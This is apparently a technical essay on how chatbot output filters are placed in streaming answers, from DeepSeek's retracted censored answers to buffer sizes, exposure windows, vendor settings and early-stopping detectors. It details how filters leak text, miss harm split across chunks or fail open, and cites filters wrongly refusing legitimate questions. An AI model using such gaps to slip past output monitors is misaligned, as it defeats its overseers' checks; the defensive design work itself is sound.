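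Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, a Fortune article of 27 January, reported that DeepSeek's answers vanished on subjects including the Tiananmen Square massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre, Then Gets Caught*, collected reports from Reddit at about the same time. One user posted a screen recording in which DeepSeek's account of the "Tank Man" photograph appears and then vanishes. Another saw a refusal replace an answer about Taiwan's status.

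The German broadcaster DW published the most detailed press test, *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025), on 31 January. Li asked DeepSeek questions in Chinese and English on subjects from politics to food. In English, DeepSeek wrote 662 words on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and deleted them seconds later. A 677-word answer on the camps in Xinjiang, which used the terms "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", and an 800-word history of Tibet each disappeared about two seconds after completion. A 700-word answer about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei stayed. In Chinese, DeepSeek mostly declined to answer or repeated the official line, so English speakers could recover text that Chinese speakers never received. Li advised people who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers quickly.

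In tests by Hong Kong Free Press, which Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) republished in February, DeepSeek did not visibly delete any answers. It gave the stock message when asked about the 1989 protests and Beijing's position when asked about Taiwan. The wording of the questions probably explains the difference, because a filter on the question can block one wording and let another through. Ablove and colleagues later found that DeepSeek blocked a direct question about 1989 before writing anything, at least in Chinese.

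These tests were informal, and none of the reporters examined the network traffic. But their results were consistent, and the traffic recordings from March 2025 confirmed that the client received the withdrawn text. AIthropology Lab still saw DeepSeek's text disappear in November 2026.

Later research has examined censorship inside the model, which leaves no withdrawn text to recover. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, about 60%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Capturing the network traffic would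 reveal only the same false answer. Pan and Xu analysed the responses that models returned, so some of the refusals may have come from a filter rather than the model.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that interpret pictures. It compares two models given the same image and the same neutral request to describe it. In six examples on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet, the uncensored model described the picture faithfully, while the other used euphemism, changed the subject or endorsed the official view. These examples don't show how often this happens.

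Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter in the company's service affects only that service, but a restriction in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, goes with every copy. In Meyer's test, which fits this explanation, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model on a laptop answered the Tiananmen and Uyghur questions whose answers the app had withdrawn. It still refused to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

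The laptop version was built on another company's model, so it may not represent DeepSeek's full model. *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* (Free Press Journal, 2026) carries an agency summary of an East Asia Forum article that says censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's models privately. Running the model without the company's filter therefore avoids retraction but may not produce a full answer.

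### Is retraction safety theatre?

Willison likened retraction to "safety theatre" when judging it as a way to avoid harm from unsafe output. Defenders of retraction can reply that it limits casual exposure, shows users that a rule exists and keeps the text out of the visible history.

The argument about casual exposure is the best of the three. Suppose Li's 677-word answer on Xinjiang took 20 seconds to appear and vanished two seconds later. Someone reading four words a second would have got through about 88 words, or 13% of it. A casual reader who didn't save the text would have missed the other 87%, while a determined reader would have saved all of it.

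Research on censorship suggests that small obstacles deter most people. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes friction as a tax on information. People put up with it for information they really want, but it discourages most of them. Retraction is a poor form of friction, though, because everyone can see it. The Social Science Research Council summarises Roberts's finding that internet users who notice blatant censorship try to get round it, and that subtler methods work better because fewer people notice them. A chatbot that types out an answer and then deletes it shows the user that the information exists and that somebody wants it hidden.

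Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used millions of actions by social media users in China to show how censorship can backfire. When people suddenly lose information they are used to having, they learn to get around the block, and the same tools give them access to material the government censored long before. The effect may be weaker for chatbots, because losing an answer that lasts a few seconds is a much smaller loss than losing a service used daily. Still, Li's advice to save answers fast is a small example of the same response.

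A notice that a rule exists won't stop a determined reader and may help them identify which text is worth keeping. It is also often too vague for anyone to learn the rule from it. DeepSeek called the subject "beyond my current scope", and Copilot only suggested another topic. A company can also announce a rule without deleting anything. In some cases, Qwen showed a warning about sensitive content but left the answer on the screen.

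Removing a withdrawn answer from the visible chat history protects people other than the one who asked, such as a parent, a colleague or the next person at a shared computer who opens past chats. This works only if the company also clears the stored conversation and any title or summary that repeats the text. It doesn't affect copies the user has saved.

Willison is right about determined readers. For everyone else, retraction is better than leaving harmful text on the page, but that is a low standard. A server that checks text before sending it, and sends a clear notice when it blocks something, limits casual exposure, states the rule and keeps the blocked text out of the conversation history. It also withholds the text from determined readers. Retraction's only advantage over this design is speed.

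### When recovery serves the user

Filters make mistakes, and the person who captures a retracted answer is often recovering their own work. Willison's podcast transcript and the ChatGPT user's survey email were both harmless. Political filters make similar errors. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested twenty models on questions about company annual reports and found that filters in Chinese models refused legitimate questions in 0.08% of attempts, sometimes for no clear reason. Whether a question got through depended as much on how he accessed the model as on which model he used.

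Spörer's rate of 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,250, is low, but harmful answers may be rarer still. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches it but also wrongly flags 0.08% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, it withdraws nine, eight of which are harmless. Most people who lose an answer could therefore have done nothing wrong, even if the filter rarely errs. These figures are only an illustration, since Spörer's rate comes from one kind of question and his cases were refusals, which left no answer to save.

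Liu and colleagues argue that a company penalized for letting prohibited content through, but not for blocking too much, will tend to block more than the rules require. Checking answers before sending them doesn't fix this, and it keeps users from recovering wrongly blocked text, so the filter's accuracy matters more in stricter designs.

Readers in censored countries have more reason to recover withdrawn answers, because a chatbot may hold information that has disappeared elsewhere. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked several chatbots about a driver who had run into a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang in April 2025. Most had no information about it, but Kimi gave a detailed answer that drew on WeChat articles that are no longer online. A retracted answer can be valuable for the same reason, though its removal is not evidence that it was accurate.

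Saving a withdrawn answer doesn't hide the person who asked for it. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number to open an account, often a mainland Chinese one, which is linked to the owner's identity card. Doubao's page sent conversation identifiers and the user's IP address, which can indicate who and where they are, to servers in China. Baidu-Chat included the full question in the requests it made to check that the user was human. Even if a reader in China captures a censored answer, the company may still have a record of the question and of the filter's decision.

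### Sorting content by what may leak

The table below is the author's judgment. "Retraction" means the company can accept the client receiving the whole answer before it disappears. "Short exposure window" means a sentence or two may reach the client, provided the server then stops the stream. "Nothing unchecked" means the server sends no text until the filter has passed it. If an answer fits two rows, the stricter one applies.

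| Content | Most that is tolerable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, mild vulgarity, dark but harmless fiction | Retraction | The text does little harm, and a mistaken deletion costs the user their work. A warning that leaves the text in place may be better. |
| Politically censored facts, where the aim is to serve the reader | Retraction | The reader gains from the text. It would be better to remove the filter. |
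| Politically censored facts, where the aim is to comply with a censorship law | Nothing unchecked | The company is liable for what it sends, and readers will save what they see vanish. |
| Technical instructions with limited potential for harm | Short exposure window | The opening sentences are worth little without the rest. |
| Instructions that could help someone kill many people | Nothing unchecked | One detail may be all that an expert lacks, and repeated attempts add up. |
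| Passwords, salaries, medical details, trade secrets | Nothing unchecked | One line is the whole loss. The model should not have access to secrets that the user may not see. |
| Self-harm methods or encouragement | Nothing unchecked | A moment's reading may do harm. The replacement message should offer crisis support. |
| Sexual or graphic material on a service that children use | Nothing unchecked | The harm comes from seeing it, and a child may see it before the filter acts. |

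## Choosing whether text is checked before or after it is sent

The server can hold the whole answer until the output filter passes it, release the answer in pieces as the filter passes each one, or send the text immediately and run the filter in parallel. Sending text sooner shortens the user's wait but lets more unapproved text reach the client.

This example assumes that the model writes 80 tokens a second, each filter check takes 0.4 seconds, and the answer is 800 tokens long, or about 600 words. A company should replace these values with its own measurements. All waiting times below start when the model begins to write.

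### Holding the whole answer

1. The model writes the answer to the end while the server stores it.
2. The filter checks the complete text.
3. The server sends the answer if it passes and a notice if it doesn't.

The client never receives an answer that the filter has rejected, so there is nothing to retract. The user waits *N*/*v* + *t* seconds, where *N* is the length of the answer in tokens, *v* is the writing speed in tokens a second and *t* is the time one check takes. In the example, the wait is 800/80 + 0.4 = 10.4 seconds. A 3,000-token answer would take almost 38 seconds. The page can show a progress indicator during the wait without revealing any of the text.

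F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails* describes a service that sits between a company's application and the model it rents. The service collects the model's full answer, checks it and returns it in one block, even if the application asked for a stream. F5 acknowledges that this breaks the live typing effect. By default, OpenAI's library of safety checks also holds the answer until the checks finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this for work where compliance is critical, and recommends streaming only for low-risk uses, because offending text may briefly appear before a check reacts.

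NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o in which the first token took 3.68 seconds to arrive on average without streaming and 0.55 seconds with it. The slowest request without streaming took 7.4 seconds. The streamed runs used the default "stream_first" setting, which sends each piece of text before checking it. The test therefore compared holding the whole answer with the design that leaks most, and didn't time the design in between, which checks each piece before sending it.

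Another published figure understates the delay users notice when an answer is held until it has been checked. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that checks answers sentence by sentence, and estimates that one check at the end of an answer adds only 36 milliseconds. That is the extra time until the answer is complete, and it leaves out the wait for the first word.

If the filter runs only at the end, the company also pays to generate text that nobody will read. Yu and colleagues' filter stopped unsafe answers early, saving an average of 64 to 451 tokens per answer, depending on the test set. A server that holds back the whole answer can make the same saving if it runs the filter while the model is writing and stops the model as soon as the filter flags the text.

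### Checking each buffer before sending it

A buffer is the amount of text the server collects before it checks or releases it.

1. The model writes until the server has collected a full buffer, say 50 tokens.
2. The filter checks the buffer while the model keeps writing.
3. If the buffer passes, the server sends it and moves on to the next.
4. If the buffer fails, the server discards it and ends the answer.

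With a buffer of *B* tokens, the first words appear after *B*/*v* + *t* seconds. In the example, that is 50/80 + 0.4, or about one second. Another buffer follows about every 0.6 seconds, and the last one arrives after 10.4 seconds, only 0.4 seconds later than without a filter.

Most readers will notice only the first second of delay, because each new buffer arrives long before they finish reading the last one. Fifty tokens make about 37 words, which take nine seconds to read at four words a second. A program that consumes the answer reads text as fast as it arrives, so it has to wait for each buffer.

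This works only if the model keeps writing during the checks. If it pauses for each result, the 16 checks in the example add 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay both ways by replaying stored answers. The average answer had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces of about ten, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for each check added 576 milliseconds. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added 36 milliseconds at any writing speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second.

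Readers don't notice the checks as long as the model takes longer to write a piece of text than the filter takes to check one. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote ten tokens in about 31 milliseconds and had to wait slightly for the filter, which raised the added delay to 102.5 milliseconds. These timings are simulated and assume the filter is otherwise idle. A filter that serves many users may take longer at busy times.

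By default, Microsoft and Amazon both check streamed text before sending it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes how this works in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. The service collects some text, checks it against the customer's policy, and either returns it or blocks it with an error, repeating this until the answer ends. Amazon Bedrock, a similar service from Amazon's cloud company AWS, does the same in its "synchronous" mode. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that this mode delays the text a little but scans every piece before the user receives it.

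Bedrock's agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have a separate setting. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, agents apply the filter every 50 characters by default, or roughly every 12 tokens. At that rate, an 800-token answer would need 64 checks. Developers can choose a longer interval, which produces larger pieces and fewer checks. The interval applies only if a developer turns on streaming for the final answer, which is off by default.

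Checking text before sending it makes the text arrive in blocks, and developers complain about this. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular chatbot-building kit, relays users' suggestion to switch Microsoft's filter to asynchronous mode, which sends text before checking it. The page also suggests a function that smooths the stream. A developer who only wants smoother typing should use the smoothing function, because the filter still checks text before it is sent.

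### Checking while sending

This design causes the retractions described earlier. The server sends each token immediately and also adds it to a buffer. When the buffer is full, the filter checks it while the stream continues.

When text is checked after it is sent, the user sees the first word almost immediately and the full answer as soon as the model finishes. The drawback is what Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call an "exposure window" in *Predict, Don't React*, a period during which users may already have seen unsafe text. The three steps determine its maximum length.

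The worst case is an offending word at the start of a buffer. The server sends all *B* tokens of that buffer before the check begins. The check then takes *t* seconds, during which the server sends another *v* × *t* tokens. The longest possible window is therefore

*B* + *v* × *t* tokens.

With the example's values, that is 50 + 80 × 0.4 = 82 tokens, or about 330 characters. If the offending word comes at the end of the buffer, the window is 33 tokens. If the word is equally likely to fall anywhere in the buffer, the average window is about 58 tokens.

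A smaller buffer reduces exposure only up to a point. A filter that checked every token would need 800 checks and still leave 33 tokens exposed, because the model writes another 32 during each check. A faster filter gives the model less time to write. With the original buffer and Yu and colleagues' 36-millisecond check, the model writes only about three tokens during a check, so the maximum number exposed falls to 53. A faster model raises that maximum, to 178 at 320 tokens a second with the original 0.4-second check.

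The formula holds only if the filter keeps up with the model. Suppose the filter checks one buffer at a time and takes 0.8 seconds for each, while the model fills a buffer every 0.625 seconds. The filter then falls another 0.175 seconds behind with each buffer, and the server sends 14 more tokens in that time. The maximum window grows from 114 tokens for the first buffer to 240 for the tenth. If the server checked text before sending it, the same backlog would make the user wait longer, but no rejected text would reach the user.

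The formula also assumes that the filter recognises the problem in the first buffer that contains it. If the problem doesn't become clear until two buffers later, the window grows by another 100 tokens. The formula is useful for planning, but only a marker test can measure the window in a working product.

### What the asynchronous modes promise

Microsoft's asynchronous filter is the best-documented example of checking text while sending it. The service returns text as soon as the model writes it, and the filter results follow separately. Microsoft guarantees the signal to stop will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, three times the window in the example. With a 50-token buffer and a model writing 80 tokens a second, the guarantee would still hold if a check took 2.5 seconds.

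In Microsoft's sample of a blocked stream, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends them word by word. It then reports that the filter for copyrighted text has flagged them, and stops. The report covers about 990 characters, and such reports apply only to text already sent, so the client had received a large part of the song before the stream stopped.

Sending text before checking it can save a second of waiting, but it can also weaken a customer's legal protection. Microsoft warns that text flagged only after delivery may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims.

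Microsoft initially limited this mode to customers who had applied and been approved, because it might deliver harmful sections that the default mode would have caught (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Any customer can now turn it on, so customers are now responsible for understanding the risk themselves.

Bedrock's asynchronous mode also sends text immediately and blocks later pieces when a scan finds a problem. AWS warns that the pieces already sent may contain inappropriate content, but doesn't give a limit like Microsoft's 1,000 characters. This mode also can't mask sensitive information, for instance by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, because masking has to happen before the text leaves the server.

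| Design | First words appear | Answer complete | Most text the client can receive after the first offending word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10.4 seconds | 10.4 seconds | None |
| Check each buffer first | 1.0 seconds | 10.4 seconds | None, if the filter recognises the problem within one buffer |
| Check while sending | Almost at once | 10 seconds | 82 tokens |

For most chatbots, checking each buffer before sending it is the best starting point, because it adds a one-second delay and prevents most of the leak. But it has a weakness that appears in the table only as a condition.

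### What earlier buffers give away

A filter can approve a buffer of text whose meaning changes when the next buffer arrives. By then the client already has the approved buffer, and the server can withhold only what follows. The filter's decision on each buffer may still have been correct given the text available at the time.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) illustrates this with a toy rule that blocks any answer containing both "color" and "shape". The text arrives in four pieces: "color", "s ", "color " and "shape". The filter releases the first three, because none completes the forbidden pair, and withholds the last, so the client receives "colors color". If the same text had arrived as a single piece, the filter would have withheld all of it. The amount that leaks therefore depends on where the server divides the text, even when the filter makes no mistakes.

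In the toy case the leak does no harm, because the rule forbids only the combination and the client never gets it. A leak can do harm when the earlier text is itself harmful and a later sentence only makes this clear. For example, a filter might classify a series of chemistry steps as schoolwork until the final paragraph names the product. The server can withhold that paragraph, but the client already has the steps, and the person who asked doesn't need the name because they knew what they wanted from the start.

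The filter should read the user's question along with the answer, as Yu and colleagues' filter does, because the question often supplies context that an early buffer lacks. Even so, on average across five test sets, their filter caught only 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. In the other 9.5%, a server that released each sentence once it had passed would have sent at least two sentences of an unsafe answer, though some of those sentences were probably harmless introductions.

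Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* also allows for this leak. It describes a system that checks each segment before displaying it, but tells developers who find a threat to revoke any harmful text already on the screen. In such a system, harmful text can be on the screen only because the filter missed it or because its meaning became clear only with a later segment. A company that checks each segment before sending it may therefore still have to retract text, though less often than one that checks while sending.

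### How much context each check needs

The simplest form of the problem is a phrase split across two buffers. For example, the marker phrase "copper walrus nineteen" is split if one buffer ends with "copper walrus" and the next begins with "nineteen". A filter that checks each buffer separately won't find the phrase, so it passes both buffers.

The usual remedy is to overlap the checks so that each one also covers the end of the previous buffer. The filter then checks all three words together and blocks the buffer that contains "nineteen". By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software checks 200 tokens at a time and carries over 50 tokens of context. Alibaba Cloud describes a similar sliding window. Each time the model has written a set number of new characters, the filter checks a longer stretch that ends with them. Alibaba says this improves accuracy because the window keeps the surrounding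 context.

Overlap helps the filter recognise the phrase, but the server has already sent "copper walrus" to the client with the previous buffer. To keep those words back, the server must hold the overlap as well as check it. After each check, it would release all but the last 50 tokens, which it would hold until the next check had passed. The filter would then see the whole of any forbidden phrase of up to 50 tokens before the server sent any part of it.

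With 50-token buffers, the first check would release nothing, so the first words would appear after the second check, at 100/80 + 0.4 = 1.65 seconds. That is about 0.6 seconds later than without the held tail. For passwords, account numbers and other short secrets, closing the gap is worth this short delay.

However, no fixed overlap is long enough for every case. Frost points out that a rule can match an opening word and a closing word with any amount of text between them. If that text is longer than the overlap, the filter will no longer have the opening word when the closing word arrives.

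The filter can avoid this by keeping track of the whole answer. The simple way is to check everything written so far each time, as Yu and colleagues do, but the work grows quickly. In the example, 16 checks would cover 6,800 tokens in total for an 800-token answer. Frost's alternative, for filters that look for fixed patterns, records how much of each pattern has been matched so far, so it never has to reread old text.

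Frost tested the method on more than 200,000 cases, with text split in different ways, and the method always blocked at the same point as a full recheck. On a text of 16,384 characters arriving 64 at a time, it took 30 milliseconds, compared with 97 for rereading everything. With pieces of 512 characters, rereading was faster, taking 12 milliseconds compared with 29. All of these times are well below the 0.4 seconds assumed in the example. Frost claims only that the method applies a fixed list of patterns exactly, not that it recognises harmful meaning.

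Neither approach can recall text the server has already released. Kavumba and colleagues train a filter to predict whether an answer is likely to become harmful. This reduces how much text leaks when the prediction is right, but the prediction can be wrong.

Only holding the whole answer removes the problem, because the filter then checks the complete text before the server sends any of it. The filter should still have access to the earlier conversation, since one answer can complete something begun in a previous one.

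A company can choose a design for each answer by checking the question first. If no unchecked text is tolerable on that subject, the server can hold the whole answer until it has been checked. For other subjects, it can check each buffer. The server has to make this choice before it sends the first token, because if a concern arises after streaming starts, it can hold back only the text it hasn't sent.

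### Buffer sizes in current products

Vendors give buffer sizes in different units, so the table converts them at four characters to a token, which is only a rough guide. The same number of bytes holds less text in some languages. For example, 1,024 bytes hold about 1,000 English letters but only about 340 Chinese characters, which normally take three bytes each.

| Product and setting | Documented size | Approximate tokens | Time to fill at 80 tokens a second |
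|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock agents, default interval | 50 characters | 12 | 0.2 seconds |
| AI Gateway, example in the manual | 50 tokens | 50 | 0.6 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, default | 200 tokens | 200 | 2.5 seconds |
| DefenseClaw, first buffer | 1,024 bytes | 256 | 3.2 seconds |
| DefenseClaw, later checks | 500 characters | 125 | 1.6 seconds |

AI Gateway and DefenseClaw are gateways, programs that pass requests and answers between an application and the models it uses. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* covers an add-on to AI Gateway that sends text to Amazon's filter. A smaller buffer of text lets the filter reject an answer sooner but requires more checks. NVIDIA adds that larger pieces, of 200 to 256 tokens, suit checks that depend on context, such as spotting invented facts. Pieces of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make the filter more likely to miss a violation spread across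 two of them.

Cisco's DefenseClaw checks text both before and after sending it. In the mode that blocks text, the gateway holds the first 1,024 bytes and checks them before sending anything. It then scans each time the answer has grown by at least 500 characters, and Cisco describes no further holding of ordinary text. If text does flow between scans, up to about 125 tokens could get out before the next one. These scans only look for fixed patterns, because Cisco considers a language model check too slow for every piece. The gateway runs its full inspection when the answer is complete, after a streamed answer has already been sent.

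Holding back the beginning of an answer is a sensible compromise if most unsafe answers can be recognized early, as they could in Yu and colleagues' tests. It does little to stop an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

### Settings that undo the protection

A buffer protects nothing unless the client has to wait for the result of the check. NeMo Guardrails collects 200 tokens for each check, but by default sends them to the client before checking them. Kong explains how many tokens its add-on collects before sending them to the filter, but not whether the user's copy is held until the filter returns a result, which a marker test would show.

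Google's terms can mislead in the same way. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* describes two ways of sending streamed text to Model Armor, Google's filtering service. "Buffered" mode collects all the pieces and checks them together, while "real-time" mode checks each piece as it arrives. These names describe how the filter reads the text, but the application that calls the service decides whether to hold the text back from its user. Only buffered mode limits the text's length, so a company that wants to check long answers whole should find out whether they fit.

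According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, streaming checks for text became available in preview on 12 May 2026. Google can also place Model Armor directly between a Gemini model and the application. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the filter intercepts responses before the application receives them, and refers to the method that returns the whole answer at once. A company that uses the separate streaming method shouldn't assume that the same protection applies. Gemini's built-in filters have a similar limitation. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that a filter that blocks a response clears its content. Clearing it protects only the text that is still on the server.

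OpenAI's moderation scores, which rate how likely a text is to be harmful, can widen the exposure window to the entire answer. A developer can request the scores along with an answer, and OpenAI advises reviewing them before showing the answer to a user. But if the developer streams the answer, the scores arrive only when the model has finished. An application that displays the stream would show all 800 tokens before the scores arrived, and the developer would then be tempted to delete a harmful answer from the screen. OpenAI also warns that streaming makes moderation harder because unfinished answers may be harder to judge. A developer who relies on these scores has to hold the whole answer or add another filter that can check it in pieces. Similarly, when the gateway Bifrost uses Model Armor, it collects the whole stream and checks the complete response.

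By default, Kong's add-on checks only the user's input, and the company must change a setting to have it check the chatbot's answer too. It also has a mode that records violations without blocking them, which is useful for trying out new rules but dangerous if someone forgets it is on. DefenseClaw's "observe" mode also forwards the text and relies on a log afterwards.

A rejection notice can reveal what the filter caught. In Kong's "verbose" mode, the error includes the matched content, so a forbidden word blocked in an answer could still reach the client. The error also includes an identifier that contains the company's Amazon account number. Kong recommends the mode only for development and trusted internal users.

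Finally, the company has to decide what happens when the filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The service reports this in an error message within the response, so the application has to look for it. A server that holds every answer but doesn't look for that error could make the user wait and still send an unchecked answer. Microsoft also notes that a request for a whole answer normally returns nothing if the filter blocks it, but in rare cases with longer answers it can return part of the text. The application should therefore release text only when the filter has confirmed that it passed, and treat a missing result as a failure.

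## Choosing what does the checking

Holding text on the server works only if the filter recognises harmful text before the server releases it. Developers train most output filters on finished answers, but a server that releases an answer in pieces needs a filter that can judge unfinished ones. An early-stopping detector is an output filter trained to do this, so that it can halt an answer midway. Researchers have published several since 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have described the ones they use on their own models.

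### Why a filter for finished answers misjudges unfinished ones

Suppose an answer so far reads "He raised the knife and brought it down". The next words could describe a murder or someone chopping an onion. A filter trained only on finished answers classifies this fragment as if it were complete.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary filters on finished answers, then tested them on both complete and growing answers. For growing answers, the filter judged the text again after every new token, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful once the filter had judged it harmful a set number of times. They chose the number, from one to ten, that worked best on separate data.

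The table shows results for their largest filters, which have about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The last row is their own early-stopping detector, the Streaming Content Monitor. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a filter's flags that are right with the share of cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Filter | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed | Macro F1 |
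|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, finished answers | 6.7% | 7.7% | 92.75 |
| Ordinary filter, growing answers | 36.8% | 1.6% | 78.60 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, growing answers | 2.3% | 2.8% | 97.45 |

The ordinary filter rarely missed harm in answers that were still being written, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues argue that such filters also stop harmful answers late, but in their figures false alarms are the bigger problem. A smaller ordinary filter, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the same problem, wrongly flagging 1.9% of harmless answers when they were finished and 20.8% while they were still being written. It scored 98.19 on finished answers, more than the largest Streaming Content Monitor, so an ordinary filter that sees the whole text can do better than the table's first row shows.

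### Labels that show where the harm begins

Training a detector for unfinished answers goes wrong if you cut up finished answers and give every piece the label of the whole. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, explains why using two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. The opening is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the detector learns to give it a 50% chance of being harmful. Kavumba and colleagues note that even words like "I" and "The" are marked as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe answer.

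Li and colleagues therefore built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,082 questions and answers with a label on every token. They made it in four steps:

1. They collected 43,628 answers. Most came from an existing dataset called WildGuard, and a model without safety restrictions wrote more of the harmful ones. Three existing filters voted on whether each newly written answer was harmful.
2. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless.
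3. They kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if every sentence was harmless.
4. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the function words, such as "of" and "with", as harmless.

The fourth step is crude because it marks every noun in a harmful sentence, even nouns unrelated to the harm. The researchers had tried two more refined methods. One compared how likely a word was in the restricted and unrestricted versions of the same model, and the other asked a strong model to pick out the harmful words. Neither gave reasonable labels when they checked the results by hand. In the finished dataset, about a third of the words in harmful answers are marked as harmful. These words are spread fairly evenly through each answer, so a detector can't learn to rely on position.

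The third step may make the detector look better than it is. Of the 29,564 harmless answers collected, 16,245 remain in the dataset, a loss of 45%, compared with 9% of the harmful ones. If the third step removed the missing harmless answers, each of them contained a sentence that looked harmful on its own. Those are the answers a detector is most likely to stop by mistake, and the test set has none of them.

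Some newer detectors don't need token labels. Cunningham and colleagues start from whole-answer labels but give almost no weight in training to tokens that the detector already scores as harmless, so it isn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening correctly when harm comes later. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses whole-answer labels, and refines them during training into an estimate of where the harm begins. Its detector checks each token before the server releases it.

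### Training the Streaming Content Monitor to stop

The Streaming Content Monitor has one component that scores each token, given the question and the answer so far. During training, another component scores the whole answer. Training minimises a total error made up of three parts:

*L* = *α* × *L*(tokens) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(whole answer) + *β* × *L*(logic)

The first two parts measure how far the scores are from the labels, and *α* and *β* set the weight of each part. The logic part connects the two kinds of judgment, since a harmful answer should contain at least one harmful token. The logic error is −ln(1 − *w* + *w* × *m*), where *w* is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and *m* is the highest probability given to any token.

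Suppose the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1. The logic error is then −ln(0.19), or 1.66, and training pushes the two scores closer together. If one token scores 0.9, the error falls to 0.09. In the opposite case, where the whole answer scores 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the error is only 0.01, so discouraging false alarms is left to the token labels. Consistent with this, the largest detector missed 2.8% of harmful answers with the logic part and 7.6% without it, but wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers instead of 0.7%.

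After training, the developers remove the whole-answer component, because an answer still being written has no last token to judge. The detector then needs a rule for when to stop the answer. Li and colleagues stop it once the detector has flagged *k* tokens anywhere in it. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, the share of flagged answers that are harmful rises from about 84% to 98%, and the share of harmful answers caught falls from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for a service that children use and a larger one for customer support.

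The detector stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average it read 18% of an answer before stopping it, or about 75 words, since harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words. If the server had been sending each answer while the detector checked it, the user would have received those words, though some would have been harmless introduction.

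The detector may owe part of this speed to reading the question as well as the answer, since 99% of the harmful answers in FineHarm came from harmful questions. The question alone isn't enough, because a filter that stopped every answer to a harmful question would also stop 37% of the harmless answers.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

A detector trained on labels like these learns to recognise harm that has already appeared. Kavumba and colleagues' detector, StreamGuard, instead estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. If an answer begins by promising bomb-making instructions but hasn't yet given any, it might pass the first kind of detector, but StreamGuard should give it a high harm score.

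Four language models each write four possible continuations of an unfinished answer. An existing filter rates all 16, and the average rating is the answer's training score. If the filter rated 12 as fully harmful and four as harmless, the score would be 0.75. Nobody has to mark where harm begins, but StreamGuard inherits any mistakes made by the filter, a version of Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the main model StreamGuard is compared with in the paper's tests, belongs to the same family.

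The tests used 813 harmful answers, each with a label on the sentence where the harm begins. An intervention is on time if the detector stops the answer by the end of that sentence, late if it stops the answer afterwards, and missed if it never does. Since all 813 answers are harmful, they can't be used to measure false alarms, so the researchers measured those on a separate set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful requests.

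The last two rows of the table show the results of training StreamGuard on the highest or the lowest of the 16 ratings instead of the average.

| Detector | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average rating | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest rating | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
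| StreamGuard, lowest rating | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

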